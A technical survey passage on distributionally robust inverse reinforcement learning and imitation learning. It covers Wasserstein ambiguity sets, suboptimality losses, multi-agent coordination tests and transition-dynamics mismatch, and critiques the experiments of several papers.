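$$\max\big(\ell_\theta(s,x)-\tau,\,0\big)-\lambda\,\lVert(s,x)-(\hat s_i,\hat x_i)\rVert\le r_i\quad\text{for every permitted }(s,x).$$

There are still infinitely many conditions, one for each place the adversary could move a pair, but linearity makes them manageable. The suboptimality loss is now the largest value of $\theta\cdot(x-y)$ over the alternatives $y$ that the signal allows, so a single maximisation can choose the new signal, the new decision and the best alternative together. Its objective is a linear gain minus a distance penalty, and its feasible set is convex, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

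Duality turns this maximisation into a minimisation over multipliers. The largest net gain is at most $r_i$ exactly when some choice of multipliers proves it, so the learner can replace infinitely many conditions with a search for one suitable choice. The equivalence requires the set of permitted pairs to have an interior point. If every recorded pair is itself permitted, the resulting program is

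$$\begin{aligned}
\min\quad &\tau+\frac1\alpha\Big(\varepsilon\lambda+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N r_i\Big)\\
\text{subject to}\quad &(C\hat s_i-d)\cdot a_i+(W\hat x_i-H\hat s_i-h)\cdot(b_i+g_i)\le r_i+\tau,\\
&\theta=W^{\top}g_i,\qquad
\left\lVert\begin{pmatrix}C^{\top}a_i-H^{\top}(b_i+g_i)\\ W^{\top}(b_i+g_i)\end{pmatrix}\right\rVert_*\le\lambda,\\
&a_i,\,b_i,\,g_i,\,r_i,\,\lambda\ge0,\qquad\theta\in\Theta,
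\end{aligned}$$

with the constraints repeated for each $i$. The multipliers $a_i$ and $b_i$ enforce the limits on the adversary's new signal and decision, and $g_i$ enforces the limits on the best alternative. With $a_i$ and $b_i$ at zero and the best choice of $g_i$, the left side of the first constraint is the suboptimality loss of the recorded decision. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the dual of the one that measures distance, and the constraint on it keeps the adversary from gaining more than $\lambda$ per unit moved.

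The learner solves for $\theta$ and all the other variables in one program, whose size grows in proportion to the number of recorded pairs. If distance is measured as the largest change in any coordinate and $\Theta$ is a polytope, this is a linear program.

The set $\Theta$ must exclude the all-zero cost. When the learner has no prior knowledge, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues suggest fixing the weight with the largest absolute value at 1 or −1. The resulting set isn't convex, but it splits into $2n$ convex pieces for $n$ weights, and the learner solves one program for each piece.

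### Inspecting the worst-case demonstrator

For any fixed $\theta$, a second convex program recovers a distribution that attains the worst case. It splits each recorded pair into two parts, one in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases and one in the rest, and the two parts may move to different signals and decisions. The worst-case demonstrator therefore has at most $2N$ signal-response pairs, so a user with only ten or twenty observations can read through them all.

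For the commuter who always takes A, with $\alpha=0.1$ and a radius of half a minute, the two parts are the 10% of mornings moved to C and the 90% that stay on A. At $v=0.40$ the CVaR is $1, the full cost of a C morning. A user can ask whether a commuter would drive five more minutes to save a dollar on the toll. If not, the distance measure or the radius may need to change.

### Quadratic costs make the worst case hard to compute

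Quadratic costs can express a preference for moderation, such as leaving close to 8:00 or buying some of each product, which linear costs cannot, but they make the adversary's problem much harder. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues prove that computing the worst-case risk of one fixed candidate is NP-hard, even with one data point and the ordinary average as the risk.

The proof places the single recorded decision at the centre of an $n$-dimensional cube and makes the radius large enough to reach every corner. The demonstrator's cost, $x^\top Qx$, is lowest at the centre, and the adversary has to find the point of the cube where it is highest, which is a known NP-hard problem. The cost can have a separate peak at many of the $2^n$ corners, and a 50-dimensional cube has about $10^{15}$ corners.

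The difficulty also arises when the cost is linear in the decision but its weights depend on the signal. For example, Theorem 5.2 does not apply when the signal is a list of prices and the cost is price times quantity.

For these cases, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues give a safe approximation, a convex program whose value is never below the true worst case, so the certificate remains valid but may be too pessimistic. The method measures distance with the 2-Wasserstein metric, so the adversary's penalty grows with the square of the distance it moves the data. If the penalty multiplier $\lambda$ is large enough, the penalty outweighs the curvature of the cost, and the adversary's net gain has a single peak again.

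The approximation is exact if a particular matrix containing $\lambda$ and the learned cost is positive definite, which the user can check after solving the program. In the experiments, this condition often held when the radius was not too large. A small radius tends to mean a high $\lambda$, so the approximation works best when the learner guards against only small departures from the observed data.

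### Noisy responses

The first experiment used simulated demonstrators with linear costs. In the largest version, each demonstrator saw a 50-component signal that set additional constraints, then chose 50 numbers between −1 and 1. The choice was random among decisions whose cost was within 1 of the minimum. The learner received ten of these decisions and the value of each true cost weight to within 1.

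The learner then had to predict 1,000 exact optimal responses, so the score measures how well it recovered the intended behaviour from a noisy record. The table compares the robust method, with a radius chosen by cross-validation, to the same method with a radius of zero. Each figure is an average over 100 simulated problems with equal numbers of signal and decision variables.

| Variables of each kind | Suboptimality loss, radius zero | Suboptimality loss, robust | Predictability loss, radius zero | Predictability loss, robust |
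|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 40 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Across all 25 combinations of sizes tested, the ball reduced the suboptimality loss by 12% to 28%, with an average of about a fifth. Its effect on predictions was much smaller, and with 30 or more decision variables, the two methods' predictability losses were nearly identical in every case. This fits the theory, since a lower suboptimality loss does not guarantee better predictions when costs are linear.

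In a smaller version with ten variables of each kind, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues also tried minimising the predictability loss directly. The robust method predicted better, and they conclude that adding robustness may help more than using the correct loss. However, they stopped the direct method after 2,000 search steps, and it found no usable solution with more than ten observations. The comparison supports using the robust method in practice, but the direct method may have done poorly because its optimisation problem is hard to solve rather than because it lacks a Wasserstein ball.

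Each error in these demonstrations was in a new random direction, so no demonstrator kept repeating the same mistake the way a commuter with a false belief about the bypass would.

### Shoppers with quadratic preferences

The second experiment simulated a shopper choosing quantities of ten products after seeing their prices. The learner assumed a quadratic utility and learned from 20 purchases. In one version, the shopper made slightly suboptimal choices. In another, measurement errors of up to 0.1 per product could produce impossible records, such as a negative quantity. In the third version, the record was exact but the shopper's utility was a sum of square roots, so no quadratic candidate could fit it perfectly.

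| Problem with the record or model | Method | Suboptimality loss | Predictability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal choices | First-order loss, no ball | 0.32 | 1.3 |
| | Suboptimality loss, no ball | 0.086 | 0.47 |
| | Suboptimality loss with ball | 0.079 | 0.39 |
| Impossible records | First-order loss, no ball | 0.092 | 0.63 |
| | Suboptimality loss, no ball | unbounded | unbounded |
| | Suboptimality loss with ball | 0.040 | 0.24 |
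| Wrong form of utility | First-order loss, no ball | 0.83 | 2.8 |
| | Suboptimality loss, no ball | 0.62 | 2.4 |
| | Suboptimality loss with ball | 0.60 | 2.2 |

Most of the improvement over the older method came from changing the loss rather than from planning for the worst case with the Wasserstein ball. When the shopper made suboptimal choices, replacing the first-order loss with the suboptimality loss cut the predictability loss by almost two thirds, and adding the ball then cut it by another 17%. With the wrong form of utility, the reductions were 14% and 8%.

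The ball was essential when the data contained impossible records, such as negative quantities. A negative quantity can appear cheaper than anything the shopper could buy. The suboptimality loss is then negative, and the learner can lower it without limit by making the preferences more extreme. The ball prevents this because it contains only distributions over possible purchases. If the radius is too small to reach any of them, the ball is empty and the method gives no answer. The best radius was typically the smallest one for which the ball was not empty, so the benefit here came mainly from moving impossible records back to possible ones.

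### Experts who balance several objectives

A single objective describes a group poorly when its members want the same things in different proportions. For example, some commuters will pay a high toll to save five minutes while others will pay nothing, and a learner with one value of $v$ would treat much of this variation as error. Dong and Zeng (2020), in *Expert Learning through Generalized Inverse Multiobjective Optimization*, instead assume that each decision minimises a weighted combination of several objectives, with weights the learner does not observe.

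They added a Wasserstein ball in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Inverse Multiobjective Optimization*. For a given $\theta$, the learner computes the best decisions for $K$ different weightings of the objectives. These are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other decision improves one objective without making another worse. The loss is the squared distance from the recorded decision to the nearest of them:

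$$\ell_K(y,\theta)=\min_{k\le K}\lVert y-x_k(\theta)\rVert_2^2.$$

This is close to the predictability loss and has the same computational difficulty. Instead of a single conic program, Dong and Zeng use a cutting-plane algorithm, which starts with a short list of places to which the adversary could move each recorded decision:

1. Find the best $\theta$ against the moves on the list.
2. For each recorded decision, search for the move that would raise the loss most after paying for the distance.
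3. Add any profitable moves to the list.
4. Repeat until no move gains more than a chosen tolerance.

The algorithm provably finishes, but the bound on the number of rounds is exponential in the number of recorded decisions plus the number of unknown parameters. In practice it needed far fewer rounds. A portfolio problem with 20 decisions and four unknown returns took eight.

The main statistical result is that the learned parameters' worst-case loss exceeds the lowest achievable one by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt N$, so four times as many decisions halve the bound. But the constants are so large that, if the noisy decisions range at least as widely as the true ones, the bound is larger than the greatest possible loss until there are more than about 9,000 decisions. The theorem shows that the method improves with data, but it cannot explain good results with 10 or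 20 decisions.

Dong and Zeng tested the method on a problem with two quadratic objectives and two decision variables, adding random errors of up to 0.25 to each variable. Over ten repetitions with between 5 and 30 observations, the robust version had lower prediction errors than the non-robust one, especially with few observations. But they reported the robust version's lowest error across five radii, from 0.0001 to 1. The smallest radius is almost the same as no ball, so choosing the best result afterwards gives the robust version an advantage that a user without the test data would not have.

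The portfolio study used real monthly returns for stocks in a blue-chip index and 20 simulated investors who balanced risk and return differently. The learner had to infer from their portfolios the expected returns that an analyst assigned to four of eight stocks. The robust estimate of the best available trade-offs was closer to the true one. Each investor's portfolio was optimal except that every holding was rounded to the nearest thousandth. The test shows that the method can separate different preferences from small measurement errors, but it did not include investors who misjudged risk or held losing stocks for too long.

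## Wasserstein balls over sequences of behaviour and over several agents

So far, each Wasserstein ball has surrounded a distribution of single decisions, such as which road to take. But a robot's demonstration or a drive through traffic is a sequence of states and actions. To put a ball around a distribution of sequences, the user first has to define a distance between two sequences.

### How far apart are two drives?

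Suppose road A is 30 kilometres long and a tracker records the commuter's position every ten minutes from 8:00 to 8:40. On Monday the commuter leaves at 8:00, so the record reads 0, 10, 20, 30, 30 kilometres from home. On Tuesday they make the same drive ten minutes later, and the record reads 0, 0, 10, 20, 30. On Wednesday they leave at 8:00 again but drive all the way in the bus lane, four metres to one side.

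| Distance measure | Monday and Tuesday (late start) | Monday and Wednesday (bus lane) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap in position at the same clock time | 6 km | under 2 m |
| Average gap after shifting time to align the drives | 0 | under 2 m |
| Ten-minute intervals with a different action (drive or stay put) | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Difference in features (minutes driving, minutes in the bus lane) | 0 | 30 minutes |

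If the user measures distance by position at the same clock time, a ball needs a radius of 0.6 kilometres to include a commuter who leaves late on one morning in ten. That ball also includes a commuter who uses the bus lane every morning, because this requires a radius of less than two metres. If the user measures distance by features instead, leaving late adds no distance. Even a ball of radius zero then contains every demonstrator whose feature totals have the recorded distribution.

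A common shortcut, which *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* calls the "bag of states" view, is to record which states appeared but not when. A commuter who drops a child at school and then stops at the bakery looks the same as one who does it the other way round, even if only the first commuter's child arrives on time. According to the survey, order has to be built into the objects being compared, the cost of moving them, or limits on which steps may match. The survey lists large-scale transport between whole trajectories as an open problem.

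*Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* (2025) points out that the usual ball around recorded trajectories treats shifts in every direction alike. It proposes learning the ball's shape from how well the resulting controller performs. That works when the user can measure performance, but in IRL the measure is the reward that the learner is still trying to find.

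### Small slips and impossible drives

Errors in a sequence can also build up. If a car drifts one centimetre off course, it will be more than a metre off after fifty steps if the gap grows by 10% per step, but almost back on course if the driver's corrections shrink the gap by 10% per step. The same early error can therefore be trivial or serious, depending on the dynamics and how the driver reacts.

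The meaning of a radius depends on whether distance is measured over actions or positions. Missing the first turn is a single wrong action, but it changes every later position until the roads rejoin. The mistake therefore counts against the adversary's radius only once if distance is measured over actions, but at every changed position otherwise. A user who is mainly worried about missed turns should probably measure distance over actions.

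The adversary may also pick a sequence that nobody could have produced. For example, it could change only the 8:20 reading in Monday's record, from 20 kilometres to 0. The average gap from the real drive would be 4 kilometres, less than Tuesday's 6. But the commuter would have to be back home at 8:20 and then cover 30 kilometres in ten minutes.

The learner can rule this out by letting the adversary choose only sequences that the dynamics permit. This never raises the worst-case loss, and it loses no coverage if the dynamics are right. When the dynamics are random, the learner must also stop the adversary from choosing the random outcomes. For example, every traffic light may be green on one drive, but no policy can make that happen on every drive. The flow conditions that Bashiri and colleagues impose on their worst-case demonstrator prevent this. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally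 Robust Offline Imitation Learning* makes a similar argument about sets over dynamics, where an earlier method was more pessimistic because its adversary could choose distributions that no permitted dynamics would produce.

### Robust imitation along a trajectory

Very little published work, even from 2025 and 2026, learns against the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball around demonstrated trajectories. The most direct example is the drone controller that Aboudonia and Hovakimyan proposed in July 2026, and it learns a policy rather than a reward. They place a separate ball around each state $x_k$ on the expert's trajectory. The main part of their loss is

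$$\max_k\ \sup_{\nu:\,W_2(\nu,\delta_{x_k})\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\nu}\,\lVert\pi(y)-\pi_*(y)\rVert,$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's policy, $\pi_*$ is the expert's, and $\delta_{x_k}$ puts all its probability on $x_k$. The learner has to agree with the expert at the recorded states and also at the worst nearby ones.

The recordings do not show what the expert would do at those nearby states. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan estimate it from the expert's action at $x_k$ and the rate at which that action changes with the state. They assume the learner knows this rate, which is reasonable when the expert is a planning program, but a human pilot's recordings would not normally include it. Because every step has its own ball, the displaced states also may not form a trajectory that the drone could fly.

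A second term in the loss keeps the drone away from unsafe areas. The target margin from each of $n$ straight boundaries is $\rho/\sqrt{\delta/n}$, where $\delta$ is the accepted risk of crossing one. With two boundaries and a 5% risk, the margin is about 6.3 times the radius $\rho$.

In simulation, the learner trained on ten flights in which an expert planner followed a circle. Three versions without the new loss entered the unsafe area, including one in calm conditions. The new policy followed the circle but left it near the boundary to stay safe. However, the comparison introduced the balls and the safety term together, so it doesn't show what the balls contributed. The radius was also chosen by trial, so the balls may not cover the disturbances the drone would meet.

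Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) use the same main title as Bashiri and colleagues' *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, but they leave the training unchanged. They add a low-level controller that corrects for disturbances and keeps the distribution of the real system's states within a known Wasserstein distance of the planned one. Their Wasserstein ball describes the controller's guarantee, and no adversary searches the ball during training.

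Other methods measure distances between trajectories or returns without planning for a worst case. *Learning to Optimize via Wasserstein Deep Inverse Optimal Control* (2018) replaces each baseline trajectory with the one that minimizes the sum of state cost and distance from the baseline. The calculation resembles the adversary's in a Wasserstein ball, but it describes a demonstrator who saves effort, not one who causes the learner the greatest loss. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) brings the distribution of the learner's returns close to the expert's. It proves that closeness in Wasserstein distance means closeness in average return, variance and CVaR at every level, so the learner also picks up the expert's attitude to risk.

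### Testing whether several agents coordinate

The closest method for learning rewards is Snow and Krishnamurthy's (2024), which treats the whole record of what several agents did over several periods as uncertain.

Their example is a network of $M$ radars tracking a target. In each period $t$, the target's movement determines a list of positive numbers $\alpha_t$, and radar $i$ responds with a signal $\beta_t^i$, such as how much power it uses in each of several ways. It helps to think of $\alpha_t$ as prices and $\beta_t^i$ as purchases. Snow and Krishnamurthy call the group coordinated if it solves

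$$\max_{\beta^1,\dots,\beta^M}\ \sum_{i=1}^M\mu^i f^i(\beta^i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha_t\cdot\sum_{i=1}^M\beta^i\le1,$$

where $f^i$ is radar $i$'s utility and $\mu^i$ is its weight in the group. An analyst sees the prices and the signals, and wants to recover the utilities.

The method comes from the economics of revealed preference, which asks whether any utility function could explain a shopper's purchases. According to Snow and Krishnamurthy's Theorem 1, suitable utilities exist exactly when there are numbers $u_t^i$ and $\lambda_t^i>0$ such that, for every agent $i$ and every pair of periods $s$ and $t$,

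$$u_s^i-u_t^i\ \le\ \lambda_t^i\,\alpha_t\cdot(\beta_s^i-\beta_t^i).$$

Here $u_t^i$ is the utility that agent $i$ got in period $t$, and $\lambda_t^i$ is what a little more budget would have been worth to it. If the agent did better in period $s$, its choice from that period must have been dearer at period $t$'s prices, by enough to explain why it did not choose it then. A linear program can check all the inequalities at once. If they hold, the analyst can rebuild a utility for each agent,

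$$\hat f^i(\beta)=\min_t\big[u_t^i+\lambda_t^i\,\alpha_t\cdot(\beta-\beta_t^i)\big],$$

and use it to predict responses to new prices.

Each inequality involves only one agent, so agents who spend separate budgets sensibly would pass the test too. The theorem also assumes that the weights $\mu^i$ stay the same in every period, but the inequalities allow the group's priorities to shift between periods. Suppose two goods cost 1 and 2, and then the prices swap. One agent buys 0.1 more of the good that became more expensive, and another buys 0.1 less of the good that became cheaper. Both pass, because the first might have had more to spend and the second less. But in each period, the group could have bought the other period's purchases with a tenth of its budget left over, so no fixed set of weights explains both choices.

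### How far noisy data are from consistency

Noise can make a coordinated group fail the test. To allow for it, Snow and Krishnamurthy add a slack $r$, which has the same units as the budget:

$$u_s^i-u_t^i\ \le\ \lambda_t^i\big(\alpha_t\cdot(\hat\beta_s^i-\hat\beta_t^i)+r\big).$$

The $\hat\beta$ are the noisy signals, and the smallest $r$ for which some $u$ and $\lambda$ satisfy every inequality measures how far the record is from consistency. Suppose a single agent spends its whole budget on whichever of the two goods costs 2. In each period, the purchase from the other period would have cost half as much. No utility can explain both choices unless $r$ is at least 0.5, which is half the budget.

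The simple way to estimate the utilities is to find the smallest slack and put the corresponding $u$ and $\lambda$ into the formula for $\hat f^i$. Snow and Krishnamurthy warn that this may work on average but go badly wrong for some draws of the noise.

### The worst record in the ball

Their robust version looks for values of $u$ and $\lambda$ that need little slack even if the true record differs from the observed one. Write $\psi$ for all the $u$ and $\lambda$ together, and $\Phi$ for a complete record of signals. The slack that $\psi$ needs for $\Phi$ is

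$$h(\psi,\Phi)=\max_{i,s,t}\Big[\frac{u_s^i-u_t^i}{\lambda_t^i}-\alpha_t\cdot(\beta_s^i-\beta_t^i)\Big].$$

The learner chooses $\psi$ to minimise the largest expected $h$ over a Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$. The centre of the ball is a single point because there is only one record. The ball contains every distribution over complete records whose total distance from the observed signals is at most $\varepsilon$ on average. Observing more periods adds dimensions to that point, not a second point, and the added dimensions affect how large the radius has to be.

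As with the earlier Wasserstein balls, a price can replace the limit on distance. The problem becomes

$$\min_{\psi,v}\ \varepsilon v_2+v_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(\psi,\Phi)-v_2\sum_{i,t}\lVert\beta_t^i-\hat\beta_t^i\rVert\le v_1\ \text{ for every possible record }\Phi,$$

where $v_2$ is the adversary's price per unit of distance. It is a semi-infinite program: it has finitely many unknowns, $2TM+2$ for $T$ periods, but a constraint for each of infinitely many possible records.

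The equivalence relies on several bounds, including a limit on the size of the noise. If signals could be arbitrarily large, the worst-case slack would always equal the observed slack plus $\varepsilon$ times the length of the longest price list $\alpha_t$. Every candidate $\psi$ would then get the same penalty, so the robust method would choose the same one as the simple method. The ball therefore changes the estimate only because the signals are bounded, and the user has to set that bound.

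### Adding the most violated constraint

Snow and Krishnamurthy solve the program by adapting the cutting-plane algorithm from *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Inverse Multiobjective Optimization*. Each of the adversary's listed moves is now a complete record. Each round adds only the record that violates the constraint most, and the algorithm stops when the largest violation is below a tolerance $\delta$.

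To find that record, the adversary solves a convex problem for each agent and pair of periods, maximising a linear gain minus a distance. With three agents and five periods there are 60 such problems, and the adversary takes the best result. Solving the program again with the longer list is harder because the constraints multiply the unknown $\lambda$ by the unknown $v$.

The theoretical limit on the number of rounds is of order $(1/\delta+1)^{2TM+2}$. For three agents and five periods, the exponent is 32, so the expression is about $2\times10^{33}$ when $\delta=0.1$. In the simulations, the algorithm needed about 10 rounds on average. The limit is much larger because the proof shows that the solutions from any two unfinished rounds must be at least a certain distance apart, then counts how many such points could fit into the whole space of $\psi$ and $v$. A 32-dimensional space can hold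 an enormous number of these points, but the algorithm visits only a few.

### What the radar simulations found

The 2024 test simulated three radars over five periods, each with a two-number signal. Snow and Krishnamurthy added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each number, set $\varepsilon=0.2$, and ran 100 simulations. They compared the set of Pareto-optimal choices under the estimated utilities with the set under the true ones, and measured error as the largest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other.

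| Method | Average error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| Without robustness | 0.0627 | 0.9012 |
| Robust | 0.0687 | 0.4624 |

The robust method cut the worst-case error almost in half but raised the average error by about 10%, which is worthwhile for an analyst who must avoid even one badly wrong estimate.

It is less clear that coverage explains the gain. The noise typically moved the fifteen signals by about ten units in total, roughly fifty times the radius, so the ball was far too small to contain the true record. The ball may have helped as regularisation does, by steering the learner away from extreme estimates. The limits on $u$ and $\lambda$ may also have contributed. Running the same algorithm with a radius of zero would separate these effects, but the paper does not report this test.

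### The 2025 extension to drones

*Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies the method to a group of drones that a radar is tracking. Here, the shared budget is a limit on how precisely the radar can measure the group, as if the drones were trying to stay hidden together.

They also add a statistical test for coordination. If the true signals satisfy the inequalities, noise can create only a limited amount of slack. The analyst simulates the noise many times to see how much slack it tends to create, and rejects coordination if the observed slack is larger than nearly all of the simulated values. If the analyst knows the noise distribution, this keeps the chance of wrongly rejecting a coordinated group at or below a chosen level.

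In simulations, the test reliably detected coordinated groups, but it became more likely to accept uncoordinated ones as the noise grew. The uncoordinated drones moved at random. Drones that each pursue their own aims sensibly without working together would be harder to distinguish from a coordinated group, since they would satisfy the same inequalities.

The robust estimates again used three agents, five periods, a radius of 0.2 and 100 simulations, but with different utilities and four noise levels.

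| Noise variance | Average error, without robustness | Average error, robust | Worst-case error, without robustness | Worst-case error, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.96 | 5.16 | 6.48 | 5.76 |
| 1 | 6.03 | 5.10 | 6.53 | 5.72 |
| 2 | 5.97 | 5.17 | 6.51 | 5.74 |
| 3 | 6.03 | 5.15 | 6.45 | 5.77 |

This time the robust method also lowered the average error, by 13% to 15%, but it lowered the worst-case error by only 11% to 12%. The algorithm again finished within about 10 rounds. At a noise variance of 1, this test differed from the 2024 test mainly in the agents' utilities, so the benefit of the Wasserstein ball seems to depend heavily on those utilities.

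Neither method's error changed much when the noise variance rose sixfold, so noise probably did not cause most of the error. Five periods may be too few to estimate three utilities accurately. If so, an analyst would gain more from observing the drones for longer than from adjusting the radius.

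## Ambiguity about the dynamics instead of the demonstrator

The ambiguity sets described so far are mostly built around the demonstrator's behaviour. Other methods treat the dynamics as uncertain instead, and they address three problems that look alike but need different remedies.

### A different vehicle, a wrong map and a mistaken commuter

The learner may have to act under different dynamics from the demonstrator's, as when it drives the van that is too tall for the bridge on road A. The commuter's record still shows a preference for short drives, and the learner can use that preference to choose road C.

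The learner's map may also be wrong. Suppose it gives 20 minutes for C, but the commuter knows that a closed lane has raised the time to 35.

The commuter may instead be wrong, as in the bypass example, where the learner's map correctly gives 20 minutes for C but the commuter still believes it takes 35.

The learner sees a map that lists C at 20 minutes and a commuter who never takes it, whether the map or the commuter is wrong. In both cases, maximum-entropy IRL infers a liking for long drives. If the map is wrong, correcting it is enough, because the commuter's choices then make sense without any change in how the learner interprets them. If the commuter is wrong, the learner has to interpret the choices using the commuter's mistaken travel time, then plan with the true one on the map. The best route also differs, since the learner should take A if the map is wrong and C if the commuter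 is.

### Rectangular sets

Most sets over dynamics are rectangular, which means that the adversary picks the worst case separately in each state. It makes one choice for all the actions in a state if the set is $s$-rectangular, and a separate choice for each action if the set is $(s,a)$-rectangular.

Rectangular sets are popular because they keep planning manageable. Chen, Yu and Haskell, whose sets combine moment and distance conditions, assume that the uncertain quantities in different states are independent. A planner with a fixed horizon can then work backwards from the last step, solving one convex problem at a time. If the adversary's choice in one state limited its choices in others, the planner could not treat the states separately.

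The drawback of a rectangular set is that it lets every estimate take its worst value at once. Suppose road A has ten traffic lights, and the learner knows only that each is red between 40% and 60% of the time. The rectangular worst case sets all ten to 60%. If the errors in the ten estimates were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance that all ten lights were red more often than estimated would be about one in a thousand.

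### How much a mismatch can cost

Viano, Huang and colleagues, in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study a learner that knows its own dynamics $T^L$ but not the demonstrator's dynamics $T^E$, and sees only how often the demonstrator visits each state. They assume the reward depends on states alone, since the action that reaches a goal in one environment may not reach it in another.

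Their first theorem compares two policies from maximum causal entropy IRL. One, $\pi_1$, comes from demonstrations in the learner's own environment, and the other, $\pi_2$, from demonstrations in the mismatched one. If $V$ is the true return in the learner's environment and $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, then

$$|V(\pi_1)-V(\pi_2)|\le\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,d(T^L,T^E),\qquad d(T,T')=\max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}|T(s'\mid s,a)-T'(s'\mid s,a)|.$$

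Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the two environments differ by moving 5% of the probability from one outcome to another, so that $d=0.1$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is 9, and the largest possible difference between two policies is 20. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 990, but the largest possible difference is only 200. For long horizons, the bound is therefore informative only when the mismatch is very small.

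### An opponent who sometimes takes the wheel

To protect against a mismatch, Viano and colleagues let the learner's dynamics vary within the set

$$\{\alpha T^L+(1-\alpha)\bar T\},$$

where $\bar T$ can be any dynamics at all. They treat this as the same set as all dynamics within distance $2(1-\alpha)$ of $T^L$. That is exact when $T^L$ is deterministic, but otherwise the distance ball is larger. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability and $\alpha=0.8$, the mixture can shift the odds to 40:60, while the ball allows 30:70.

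Searching over dynamics is awkward, so they replace the adversary with an opponent who takes over the learner's action with probability $1-\alpha$ and makes the worst available move. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Compute how often the learner and opponent together visit each state.
2. Adjust the reward of each state until those visits match the demonstrator's.
3. Solve the game again for the new rewards.

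The user then removes the opponent and keeps the learner's policy. The opponent is weaker than an adversary that controls the dynamics, because it can only choose among the learner's own actions. For example, it can turn the commuter's car onto the wrong road but cannot close a road.

Viano and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a three-state example, which can be restated in terms of roads. Suppose there are two roads, A and B, and a misleading sign sends the commuter onto B on 10% of mornings. The learner has satellite navigation, so it never takes a wrong turn. Ordinary IRL makes it match the commuter's time on each road, so it deliberately takes B on 10% of mornings. With an opponent who takes over 10% of the time and always picks B, the learner can match the commuter's record while always choosing A itself. If the opponent takes over only 5% of the time, the learner must still choose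 B itself on about 5% of mornings.

The method can therefore remove slips from a demonstration, but the user has to know how often they occur. If the commuter took B on purpose, perhaps to visit a relative, the same opponent would remove those visits too.

The example also shows that the general bound can be much larger than the actual loss. The loss from ordinary IRL is $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}d$. Both this loss and the bound grow in proportion to the mismatch, but the loss is only $1-\gamma$ times the bound, or a tenth of it when $\gamma=0.9$. The paper calls the bound tight, which is fair only for its dependence on the mismatch. The bound for the robust method is looser still, because it adds $2(1-\alpha)R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. However, when none of the learner's policies reproduces the demonstrator's visits, a suitable $\alpha$ may give the robust method the better bound.

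The main experiments used five grid environments in which up to 20% of the demonstrator's moves and up to 10% of the learner's led to a random cell. The demonstrator was always optimal in its own environment. As the mismatch grew, the ordinary learner's return declined steadily, while the robust learner's return stayed close to that of a planner that knew the true reward. When the demonstrator's environment had little noise, the robust learner sometimes did slightly worse.

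These comparisons use the best of four opponent strengths, from 5% to 20%, so they show how well the method can do when the strength is well chosen. When the opponent was too weak, performance declined nearly as much as with ordinary IRL, and when it was too strong, performance fell slightly. Viano and colleagues suggest setting the strength to half the estimated distance between the two environments, which is roughly 20% for the largest mismatch they tested. This rule requires a rough model of the demonstrator's environment, which is the information the learner was missing.

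### The same expert under altered physics

*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, by Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, studies a learner whose environment may change after training. The learner starts from a behaviour foundation model, a neural network trained on recordings of a robot exploring without a particular task. The network can produce many policies $\pi_z$, each specified by a short list of numbers $z$. To imitate an expert, the learner searches only for a suitable $z$, which takes minutes rather than hours.

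The adversary can change each transition distribution by up to $\varepsilon'$ in total variation distance, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The learner solves

$$\min_z\ \max_{T}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_T}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi_z(s),\pi_D(s))\big],$$

where $\pi_D$ is the expert's policy, $\rho_T$ is the distribution of states it would visit under dynamics $T$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the squared difference between the learner's and expert's actions. Changing the dynamics affects only how often each state matters.

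RBFM-Light, the simpler of two algorithms, lets the adversary change the state distribution directly. With the radius of 0.8 that Agrawal and colleagues use, the adversary moves 80% of the probability to the recorded state with the highest loss and leaves the rest on the other states where the learner does worst. RBFM-Heavy adds flow conditions to ensure that the expert's policy could produce the altered distribution under some dynamics.

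That radius is hard to link to physical changes. With $\gamma=0.99$, the theory guarantees that RBFM-Heavy's set covers shifts of at most 0.8% in each transition distribution. In a deterministic simulator, even slightly stronger gravity changes the next state, which shifts the transition distribution by a total variation distance of 1, the maximum. The algorithms can also only reweight states that the expert visited in normal conditions. Coverage therefore cannot explain good results under altered physics. More likely, optimizing for the worst case forces the learner to imitate the expert well in every recorded state, including the rare ones.

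Agrawal and colleagues tested the methods on 12 tasks across three simulated robots, with four expert trajectories per task and changes such as 35% stronger gravity or doubled body mass. Both robust versions did better than the ordinary method as the changes grew, and RBFM-Heavy usually did best. On the cheetah robot, extra joint friction reduced the ordinary method's return to almost zero at levels where the robot could still run with RBFM-Heavy. All the methods failed when the quadruped's motors became too weak for the task.

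| Method | Time per task |
|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation with a foundation model | 1 minute |
| RBFM-Light | 5 minutes |
| RBFM-Heavy | 10 minutes |
| DRBC, a robust method trained on one task | 5 hours 23 minutes |
| BE-DROIL, a robust method trained on one task | 6 hours 10 minutes |

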